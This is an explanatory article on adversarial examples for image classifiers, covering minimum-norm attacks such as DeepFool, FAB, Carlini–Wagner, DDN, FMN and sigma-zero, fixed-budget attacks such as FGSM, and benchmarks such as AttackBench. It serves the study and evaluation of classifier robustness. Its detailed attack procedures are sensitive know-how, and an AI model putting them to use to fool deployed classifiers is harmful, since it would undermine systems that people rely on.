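# Minimally perturbed adversarial examples: why they sit close to the decision boundary and when a second perturbation corrects them

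## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning classifier that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The best-known examples are images. A person sees the same stop sign before and after the change, but the classifier labels the changed image as a speed limit sign. Many methods for making such images look for the smallest change that flips the label, so the resulting image sits very near the decision boundary, the dividing line between two labels. Another small change can then flip the label again, often back to the right one. Researchers disagree about how much a defender can rely on this.

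The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the discovery of an effective gradient-based method for making adversarial examples to 2013, when two groups found it independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues wanted to test detectors of malicious PDF files, and described the method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were studying what image networks learn, and coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

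### From pixels to class scores

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a greyscale image of h × w pixels is a vector x of hw numbers, each between 0 and 1, and a colour image is a vector of 3hw numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Three collections of labelled images recur throughout the research:

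- MNIST: handwritten digits from 0 to 9, greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels, so 784 numbers per image.
- CIFAR-10: small colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels, so 3,072 numbers.
- ImageNet: colour photographs in 1,000 classes; many networks take them at 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers.

The network turns x into one raw score per class, called a logit and written z₁(x), z₂(x) and so on. The predicted label is the class with the highest logit. In a last step, the softmax function takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The resulting numbers are positive and add up to one, and people read them as probabilities. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest softmax output.

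How firmly the classifier prefers a class k is a matter of its lead over the strongest rival. The logit margin of class k measures that lead:

mₖ(x) = zₖ(x) − max zⱼ(x), taking the maximum over all classes j other than k.

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the margins of the three classes are 2, −2 and −4. Only the predicted class can have a positive margin. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, so both of those classes have a margin of zero. One can picture it as a surface that divides the space of all possible images into regions, each with a single label.

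Multiplying every logit of a network by ten makes all the logit margins ten times larger and the softmax output look far more certain, but it changes no image's label and doesn't move the decision boundary. A logit margin therefore doesn't measure an input's distance to the boundary. Some of the literature also uses "margin" for that distance, which is measured in pixel values.

### Gradients and what an attacker can see

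Training a network means asking how its errors respond to small changes in its weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks how the scores respond to small changes in the pixels. The answer is the gradient with respect to the input, a list with one entry per pixel value. For a small perturbation δ (the change added to the image), the margin of the original class k moves roughly in proportion:

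mₖ(x + δ) ≈ mₖ(x) + the sum over all i of (∂mₖ/∂xᵢ) · δᵢ.

The gradient points in the direction in which the margin rises fastest. An attacker therefore lowers the margin by changing the pixel values in the opposite direction, recomputing the gradient, and repeating until the margin is negative.

The chain rule supplies the gradient at little cost. Biggio and colleagues write it out for a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1. If vⱼᵢ is the weight from pixel i to hidden unit j, hⱼ the output of that unit and wⱼ the weight from it to the final output, then

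∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · the sum over all j of wⱼ hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) vⱼᵢ.

Each factor is a number that the network already holds or has just computed. The formula also shows a practical reason for working with logits, the scores before the last squashing step. When the output g is close to 0 or 1, the factor g(1 − g) is close to 0 (about 0.001 at g = 0.999), so the gradient shrinks even though the image may be no harder to attack. The logit's gradient doesn't contain this factor.

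Computing any of this directly requires the model's weights. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. NIST describes white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system and acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption. Analysts make it to test a system against the worst case. An attack is adaptive if the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it.

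In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, as a customer of a cloud service does. Some services return a confidence score for every class, and a score-based attack can estimate the gradient from how those scores change as the input changes. Estimating it once for a CIFAR-10 image by changing one input value at a time takes more than 3,000 queries, but according to NIST, recent techniques often need fewer than 1,000 for the whole attack. Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. An attacker can also train a substitute model and attack it with full access, and the resulting adversarial examples often fool the real target too. The term "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance because, as Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, anyone attacking an image classifier knows what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels.

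### The size of a change

"Slightly changed" needs a measure. Nearly all the work on images uses one of four, which go by the name of ℓp norms. For p = 1 and p = 2 the definition is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … )^(1/p).

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many values have changed. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, while other attacks count each colour separately.

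Suppose an attacker alters three pixels of an MNIST digit, by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2. The ℓ0 size is 3 and the ℓ1 size is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. The ℓ2 size is the square root of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04, which is 0.3, and the ℓ∞ size is 0.2. Two other changes with the same ℓ2 size look quite different by the remaining measures:

| Change to a 784-pixel image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels, by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
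| One pixel, by 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Every pixel, by about 0.011 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 0.011 |

The change in the last row is less than three steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. Which perturbation counts as smallest depends on the chosen distance metric. Minimising ℓ0 or ℓ1 concentrates the change in a few pixels, while minimising ℓ2 or ℓ∞ spreads it out. Biggio and Roli compare the effect of an ℓ1 attack to salt-and-pepper noise, and that of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks to a blur that the eye cannot make out. Carlini and Wagner note that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

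### Two attack problems

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label chosen in advance. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest of all the targeted ones, so a targeted attack needs a perturbation at least as large, and its size depends heavily on the target. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) note in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that the perturbation is larger for target classes to which the model initially gave less confidence.

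The search can take two forms, whatever label the attacker wants. We write k for the correct label of the clean (unattacked) input and assume that the classifier predicts k for it.

| | Minimum-norm attack | Fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | minimise ‖δ‖ₚ | maximise the loss at x + δ |
| Condition | the label of x + δ is not k | ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε |
| Pixel range | every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1 | the same |

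The loss is high when the classifier is badly wrong. Common choices are the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to class k, and the difference of logits, which is the margin mₖ with its sign reversed. The attacker or the evaluator sets the budget ε beforehand. Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem in its targeted form with the ℓ2 norm, and Biggio and colleagues posed the fixed-budget problem. The names vary from paper to paper. For instance, *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses the terms "zero-confidence" and "fix-perturbation" attacks.

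Only the minimum-norm problem requires a point on the boundary. Suppose its solution lay well inside the region of a wrong label. Since the scores change continuously, the perturbation could be shrunk slightly and the label would still be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that the perturbation was already the smallest possible. The solution must therefore lie where the scores tie. In practice, as Zhang and colleagues explain, attackers require a very small lead for the wrong class, so that the image ends up on the wrong side of the boundary. The argument depends on the norm shrinking along with the perturbation. It holds for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but halving a change to three pixels leaves its ℓ0 size at 3, so an attack that minimises ℓ0 alone need not stop at the boundary.

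For example, suppose a two-class classifier has a margin that is linear in the pixels. At the clean input, the correct class has a margin of 2, and the margin's gradient has an ℓ2 length of 4. The best perturbation of size s lowers the margin to 2 − 4s. A minimum-norm attack stops at s = 0.5, where the margin is zero. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.3 fails because the margin is still 0.8. With ε = 1, it uses the whole budget because it has no rule for stopping at the boundary, and it ends 0.5 beyond the boundary with the wrong class ahead by 2.

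*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than a hundred attack implementations, treats keeping the perturbation small and making the error confident as opposite ends of a single trade-off. The choice between these goals is separate from how much access the attacker has to the model. For example, some decision-based attacks look for a minimum-norm perturbation without gradients, using only the model's output labels to move along the boundary towards the clean image.

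### Near the boundary, and by whose choice

The distance from the clean input to the decision boundary depends on the classifier and the image, while the distance from the adversarial example back to the nearest boundary, its depth, depends on where the attack stopped. Real attacks solve the minimum-norm problem only approximately. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem has no closed-form solution and that the size of any perturbation an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. A mediocre minimum-norm attack may therefore reach a part of the boundary farther from the clean input than necessary and still produce an image with almost no depth.

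Morimoto and colleagues base a defence on this. They reason that if a minimally perturbed image lies so near the boundary, another perturbation will probably change its label, and that a defender, who normally has full access to the model, can attack the suspect image again to recover the label it had before the first attack. Biggio and Roli, however, had listed the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed as the main misconception about such attacks. The disagreement depends on what an adversarial example's closeness to the boundary implies and who controls it. The classifier determines how far away the boundary is, and the attacker chooses which of the two problems to solve. The defender receives only the finished image, without the clean original, the perturbation, or any indication that an attack took place.

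## How minimum-norm attacks find a point just across the boundary

For a linear classifier, one formula gives the smallest perturbation. Suppose a classifier with two classes takes two numbers and computes

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5,

assigning one label when f is positive and the other when f is negative. (The example ignores the usual pixel range of 0 to 1.) At the clean input x = (3, 4), f is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and has an ℓ2 length of 5, so f can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance, and the boundary is 20/5 = 4 away. The shortest route runs directly against the gradient:

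δ = −(20/25) · (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2).

This step leads to (0.6, 0.8), where f is 0 and the classes tie. The attacker has to go a little further to change the label. Lengthening the step by 2% leads to (0.552, 0.736), where f = −0.4. The perturbation is now 4.08 long, so it crosses the boundary by 0.08, which is the adversarial example's depth.

The other norms have similar formulas. The smallest ℓ∞ change lowers both inputs by 20/(3 + 4), or about 2.86. The smallest ℓ1 change lowers only x₂, which has the larger weight, by 20/4 = 5.

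A neural network's gradient changes from point to point and its boundary curves, so the linear formula no longer gives the answer in one step. Some attacks apply the formula repeatedly, some turn the requirement of a wrong label into a penalty, and others adjust the permitted size of the perturbation after each success or failure.

### Repeating the linear step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the network as if it were linear around the current point, take the step that would be right for that linear classifier, and repeat. With many classes, each round goes as follows:

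1. For every rival class, compute the gap between its logit and that of the original class, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide the size of the gap by the ℓ2 length of its gradient. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that rival.
3. Move to the point where the linear approximation predicts a tie with the nearest rival.

The rounds end when the label changes. For two classes this is Newton's method for finding a zero, which can approach the zero from one side without ever passing it. For f(x) = x² − 1, starting from x = 3, the steps lead to 1.667, then 1.133, then 1.008, and f stays positive throughout. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02. Here that increases the perturbation from 1.992 to 2.032, which takes x to 0.968, just past the boundary at 1.

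If f falls faster than the linear approximation predicts, a step can also land well beyond the boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as the label is wrong and doesn't move back toward the boundary. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) measured this effect on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 network. They scaled each DeepFool perturbation by a factor between 0 and 1 and checked whether it still fooled the network. If the perturbations were minimal, the success rate would drop sharply as soon as the factor fell below 1. It dropped sharply only at about 0.9, so a typical perturbation could be shortened by roughly 10% without changing its direction and still fool the network.

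The direction was often wrong as well. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so the perturbation should be parallel to the gradient there, with a cosine of 1 between them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations had a cosine of 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on the larger WRN-28-10. A low cosine means the path meets the boundary at a shallow angle, so it can be much longer than the minimum.

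Two later attacks keep DeepFool's linear step and add a pull towards the clean image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, which introduced an attack known as FAB, point out that DeepFool looks for the boundary quickly but has no incentive to find a part of it near the original. In each round, FAB computes two projections onto the same linearised boundary, one from the current point and one from the clean image, and moves to a weighted average of them. The weight on the clean image's projection is

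α = d(current) / (d(current) + d(clean)),

up to a fixed maximum, where d is the distance to the linearised boundary. When the current point is already close to the boundary, α is small and the attack stays where its linear approximation is accurate. A slight extrapolation beyond the predicted tie helps it across.

Each time FAB finds a point with a wrong label, it moves back towards the clean image by shrinking the perturbation to 90% of its size, then starts another round from there. It therefore follows the boundary while the perturbation shrinks. At the end, it searches the straight line between the best adversarial example and the clean image, using the margins at both ends to estimate where the line crosses the boundary. In the linear example, f is 20 at the clean input and −0.4 at the point 4.08 away. The estimated crossing is 0.4/20.4 of the way back, a distance of 0.08, which removes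 DeepFool's overshoot exactly. The estimate is imperfect when f is curved, so FAB repeats it for a total of three estimates, each time replacing one end of the segment with the new point.

Croce and Hein also prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the image FAB returns. Such scaling does change the gradient of the cross-entropy, which can cause attacks that depend on that gradient to fail.

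SuperDeepFool corrects the direction instead. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient w of the logit gap at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation r that is parallel to w:

r ← (r · w / ‖w‖²) w.

Suppose that in the linear example an attack has reached the boundary by lowering both inputs by 2.857, a perturbation of length 4.04. Its dot product with w = (3, 4) is −20, so a single projection onto w gives −20/25 times (3, 4), or (−2.4, −3.2), the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. On a curved boundary, the projected perturbation may leave the point on the correct side, in which case the algorithm runs DeepFool again from there. It stops when a projected point is misclassified. On a CIFAR-10 network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reduced the median ℓ2 perturbation from 0.15 with DeepFool to 0.10, using 32 gradient computations per image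 instead of DeepFool's 14. Repeating the projection three times after each DeepFool step reduced it only to 0.14. They suspect that repeated projections undo the progress towards the boundary.

### Turning the wrong label into a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues had taken a different route two years before DeepFool. Their requirement that the image receive the target label is hard to optimise directly, so they minimised

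c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, target)

while keeping all pixels in range. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in the target, and the constant c sets the price of distance. They solved the problem for a series of values of c with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that builds up an estimate of the function's curvature. If the loss were convex, the method would give the exact minimum. For a neural network it gives an approximation.

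The search over c is what brings the result to the boundary. Take the linear example again and let s be the distance moved in the best direction, so that the correct class leads by 20 − 5s. With cross-entropy as the loss, setting c = 0.5 gives an optimum at s = 4.44, well past the boundary at 4, since extra confidence is still worth the extra distance. At c = 2.5 the optimum lies exactly on the boundary, and above 2.5 the attack fails. The best setting is therefore the highest price at which the attack still works. (The paper prints "minimum c", which looks like a slip, since c multiplies the norm in its formula.)

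Carlini and Wagner changed the loss so that the reward for confidence ends at the boundary. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(highest other logit − target logit, 0).

The constant now multiplies the loss, so a larger c puts more weight on success. While the target class trails, both terms matter. Once it leads, the loss is zero, so further descent only reduces the norm and moves the image back towards the original. A confidence parameter, which they set to 0 in these attacks, can require the target class to lead by more. In the linear example, the objective is s² + c · max(20 − 5s, 0). For c below 1.6, the minimum is at s = 2.5c, short of the boundary. For c of 1.6 or more, it is exactly on the boundary, at s = 4.

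Although any large c would work in theory, in practice a large c makes the first steps of gradient descent follow whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, regardless of distance. The attack can then reach the boundary farther from the input than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. They therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

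No single constant works for all images. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues plotted the best constants for MNIST and found that they ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each.

The choice of loss also affects the search. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Along the line from a clean image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability barely changes at first. For cross-entropy, they measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is then far too large near the boundary, where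 the attack should balance loss against distance. Using the logit difference as the loss avoids most of this problem.

Implementations also keep the best result found so far. In the pseudocode of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for attacks and defences, a new image replaces the stored one only if its loss is zero and it is closer to the original. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concludes that, unless the attack requires the wrong class's score to lead by a set margin, a slight further perturbation may undo the misclassification.

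Image files limit how near the boundary the result can lie, because they store each value as one of 256 levels while the optimiser works with continuous numbers. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely changed the success rate of the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.1, but their own perturbations were so small that they had to account for it. When rounding makes an attack fail, they change one pixel value at a time until it works again. Rony and colleagues round the image in every iteration, so their attack tests the image that would be stored.

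### Shrinking and growing the permitted norm

Searching for c takes thousands of iterations because every new value requires another optimisation. The attack of Rony and colleagues, known as DDN, has no penalty. It sets the length of the perturbation directly and lets the gradient choose only the direction. In every iteration it does the following:

- It takes a step that raises the cross-entropy of the correct class.
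- If the previous image had a wrong label, it lowers the permitted norm by 5%. Otherwise, it raises the norm by 5%.
- It rescales the perturbation to exactly that norm and clips the pixels to their valid range.

In the linear example the direction is correct from the start, so only the norm has to change. The norm starts at 1 and passes 4 after 29 increases, reaching 4.116. The next iteration reduces it to 3.910, which fails, and the one after raises it to 4.106, which succeeds. A decrease followed by an increase multiplies the norm by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each pair of iterations lowers the successful norm by 0.25%. After eleven such pairs it is 4.004. DDN returns the successful image with the smallest norm, which here lies 0.004 beyond the boundary.

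Rony and colleagues report that untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images took less than 10 minutes with DDN and over 35 hours with Carlini–Wagner, and that DDN produced smaller perturbations. They chose the 5% factor to suit images with 256 pixel levels. Over 100 iterations, it can shrink the norm from 1 to about 1.5/255, small enough to find an adversarial example that changes one pixel value by one level, if one exists.

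DDN works only with the ℓ2 norm. Pintor, Roli and colleagues extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN, described in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. Until FMN finds an adversarial example, it sets the permitted norm to the current norm plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance. In the linear example, it would go directly to 20/5 = 4, without DDN's 29 increases. After finding an adversarial example, it raises or lowers the norm by a percentage that shrinks as the attack proceeds, which dampens the swings across the boundary.

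FMN also treats the norm as an upper limit, whereas DDN rescales every perturbation to the exact length. Pintor and colleagues explain that rescaling hinders the search when the norm favours sparse changes. They also replace cross-entropy with the logit difference, which is less prone to saturation. Within each limit, FMN tries to maximize the confidence of the misclassification, as a fixed-budget attack does. The result still ends near the boundary because FMN lowers the limit after each successful perturbation.

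### Changing as few values as possible

The ℓ0 norm takes only whole-number values, so it provides no gradient, and finding its true minimum is NP-hard. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack repeatedly runs their ℓ2 attack, identifies pixels that contribute little, resets them to their original values and bars the attack from changing them again. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails and returns the last successful result.

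Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

ℓ̂₀(δ) = the sum over all i of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.989, while a change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09. The attack minimises the sum of these contributions, divided by the number of input values, plus a loss that is at least 1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong. After the label becomes wrong, only the size of the perturbation affects the objective, as with Carlini–Wagner. The attack needs no constant c, so it does not have to search for one.

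The smooth count tends to leave many tiny nonzero changes, so σ-zero erases all changes below a threshold in every iteration. The threshold starts at 0.3. σ-zero raises it when the model misclassifies the image and lowers it when the model classifies the image correctly. The image therefore moves back and forth across the boundary, much as it does in DDN.

But σ-zero is an ℓ0 attack, so it can go past the boundary. In the linear example, lowering x₂ by 5 reaches the boundary and lowering it by 8 goes well past it, but both change only one value. The algorithm replaces a stored result only with one that changes fewer values, so it could keep the deeper point. Of the attacks here, σ-zero has the weakest link between a small perturbation and a small depth.

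### When a fixed-budget attack ends near the boundary

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss).

BIM, the iterative version of FGSM, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the total change to the budget. Neither method is designed to minimise the perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM as designed for speed. In the linear example, FGSM with a budget of ε = 4 lowers both inputs by 4 and takes f to −8. This puts the point 8/5 = 1.6 beyond the boundary, twenty times as far as DeepFool's 0.08.

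An implementation can, however, run FGSM at increasing values of ε. Suppose it tries ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and returns the first image with a wrong label. It stops at ε = 2.9, where f = −0.3 and the depth is 0.06. The direction is still FGSM's, but the stopping rule is now that of a minimum-norm attack, so the last increment in ε limits the depth. If BIM stops at the first wrong label, it is also at most one small step past the boundary.

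The search must be run separately for each image to end just across the boundary. To compare FGSM with DeepFool, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of a dataset. Because every image got the same ε, images that needed a much smaller one ended far beyond the boundary. The average FGSM perturbation was about five times as large as DeepFool's on small networks and 25 times as large on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. On some datasets, even a very large ε left some images correctly classified, because a single straight step can miss the region where the network misclassifies the image.

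Scionis and colleagues build the search into the attack. They start from APGD, a strong fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size, and let the budget vary for each image. Their version estimates the first budget from the gradient, shrinks it towards the best perturbation after every success, and enlarges it after a failure. The change takes only a few lines of code, but the attack now ends at the boundary instead of using the whole budget. An experiment that measures how far "FGSM" or "BIM" examples lie past the boundary therefore means little unless it also reports how the implementation chose ε.

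### How near the results come to the true minimum

All these attacks can stop at a part of the boundary that isn't the closest to the input. Measuring how much larger than necessary this makes the perturbation requires knowing the true minimum, which Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed for a very small network in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. By running it with different distances, they narrowed the minimum down to within 0.001.

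The network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. Researchers ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels, and then searched for the smallest perturbation that could be proved minimal. For the ℓ∞ norm, 38 of the 90 proofs finished in time. In those cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, with an average reduction per case of 11.6%. On a second copy of the network, trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust, the average reduction was also 11.6% for ℓ∞, with 81 proofs completed, and 6.3% for ℓ1, with 64.

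In many cases the attack did much worse than average, and the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than its result. Gradient descent had moved away from the best point at the start and settled in a local minimum. A small initial push towards the known answer made it converge there, but random pushes did not help much. The large misses also clustered by image. For one image of a 9, the true minima for the various target labels were 21% to 47% smaller. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless concluded that iterative attacks come close to the optimum, which is fair for the averages on a network of this size. The proofs require too much computation for large networks, so the study can't show whether the gap stays at 12% for an ImageNet classifier.

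Mathematical guarantees for larger networks are weaker. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary if the starting point is near enough, the gradient never becomes too small, and it doesn't change too quickly. They don't prove that this is the nearest point. They also restate a proposition from a 2022 paper by Brau, Rossolini and colleagues on estimating the minimal perturbation with a provable error. For any angle, however small, there is a zone around the boundary where the gradient at a point differs by less than that angle from the gradient at the nearest boundary point. A linear step from inside this zone therefore goes almost directly toward that nearest point. The zone's width depends on the network, and the proposition alone doesn't guarantee that a clean image lies inside it.

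For large networks, researchers mostly compare attacks with each other. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report these median ℓ2 perturbations:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary network | ImageNet, ordinary network | ImageNet, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
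| FAB | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

On the ordinary ImageNet network, DeepFool's median perturbation is more than three times the size of the smallest median, so its perturbations were far from minimal. The agreement among the last three attacks is more encouraging, but they could all be missing the same smaller perturbations. The comparison also comes from the inventors of the attack that performed best.

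Cinà and colleagues designed AttackBench to deal with that last problem. They note that each new attack beats earlier ones in the paper that introduces it, but each paper uses its own models, settings and computing time. AttackBench tests 20 attacks on the same models with the same maximum number of queries, where a query is one forward pass through the network to compute the scores or one backward pass to compute the gradient. Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and the tests exposed five programming errors. Many implementations also return the last image they computed even if an earlier one was better. AttackBench keeps the best image from all the queries, so even a fixed-budget attack's recorded result can be closer to the boundary than its last image.

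Its measure of quality, which Scionis and colleagues adopt under the name Attack Optimality Index, starts from the robustness–perturbation curve. The curve plots, for each perturbation size ε, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack has found no adversarial example of size ε or less. It begins at the network's ordinary accuracy and falls as ε grows. A stronger attack finds smaller perturbations and so produces a lower curve. The best available curve, or "attack frontier", takes for each image the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool has found. The index compares areas under the curves, up to the size ε_min at which the frontier reaches zero:

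index = (ρ₀ · ε_min − area of the attack) / (ρ₀ · ε_min − area of the frontier),

where ρ₀ is the ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a network classifies all four images in a test set correctly, and the smallest known adversarial perturbations have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. An attack finds perturbations of sizes 1, 2, 4 and 5. The frontier reaches zero at 4, and the area under it is the average of the four smallest sizes, 2.5. The attack's curve is cut off at 4, so its last perturbation counts as 4 instead of 5, and the area is the average of 1, 2, 4 and 4, which is 2.75. The index is (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.83. An attack that matches the frontier on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing up to ε_min scores 0.

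No single attack is best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues combine several and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. They built their ensembles on 17 defended networks, repeatedly adding whichever attack, or longer run of one, improved the index most per extra query. They then tested them on 13 other defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. The standard of comparison was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the main public ranking of defences relies on. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the points with straight lines. With 12,000 queries per image for the ensembles, the results on the 13 defences were:

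| Norm | Mean index, AutoAttack | Mean index, ensemble | Defences on which the ensemble did at least as well over the whole curve | The same at AutoAttack's usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 |

The whole-curve comparison favours the ensembles, which Scionis and colleagues tuned for that measure, while the single budget favours AutoAttack. Under ℓ∞ the winner depends on which comparison is used, although AutoAttack led by only 0.2 percentage points on average at the single budget. Under ℓ2 the ensembles did better by 1.5 points on average. The largest gap was on an ImageNet defence that kept 20.3% of images safe from AutoAttack but only 15.5% from the ensemble, so AutoAttack had missed an adversarial example within the budget for nearly one image in twenty.

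An index of 99% means that an ensemble nearly matches the best attacks in the pool, which includes the ensemble's own members, not that its perturbations are within 1% of the true minimum, which nobody knows for these networks. The pool also contains only attacks that follow gradients, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, it can't fairly test defences that hide or distort the gradient, where such attacks may never reach the boundary. The penalty method, Carlini–Wagner, can fail badly. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues on an MNIST network trained to be provably robust, it fooled the classifier on fewer than 5% of images, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them with a median perturbation of 1.37.

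## Why the boundary lies so near and the change is hard to see

In the comparison above, the best attack changed the label of a typical ImageNet photograph with an ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, this perturbation would change each value by about a fifteenth of a grey level. The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label depends on the logit margin of the correct class and the magnitude of that margin's gradient.

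### The margin divided by the gradient

Write g for the gradient of the margin mₖ at the clean input. As before, a small perturbation δ changes the margin by roughly g · δ. Hölder's inequality limits that change:

|g · δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For every gradient there is a perturbation that reaches the limit. To bring the margin down to zero, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation of size

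distance ≈ mₖ(x) / ‖g‖_q.

ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Dividing the margin of 20 in the earlier linear example by the gradient's ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms (5, 7 and 4) gives the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances found there, respectively. With many classes, the distance is to the nearest boundary with another class, as in DeepFool. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves the same relation for the training loss, showing that an attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of its gradient.

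Suppose a 224 × 224 colour image has a margin of 10 and every gradient entry is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing any single value from black to white moves the margin by only 0.01.

| Size of the change measured by | Dual norm of the gradient | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1,505 | 0.0066 |
| ℓ2 | 3.88 | 2.58 |
| ℓ1 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The ℓ∞ distance is 1.7 grey levels out of 256. Each changed value lowers the margin by only 0.000066, but the attacker chooses the sign of every change to match the gradient, so all 150,528 reductions add up.

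If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel. The typical total would be 0.026 instead of 10, smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388. Random noise would need an ℓ2 norm of about 1,000 to move the margin as far as the attack does, or about 2.6 per value, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

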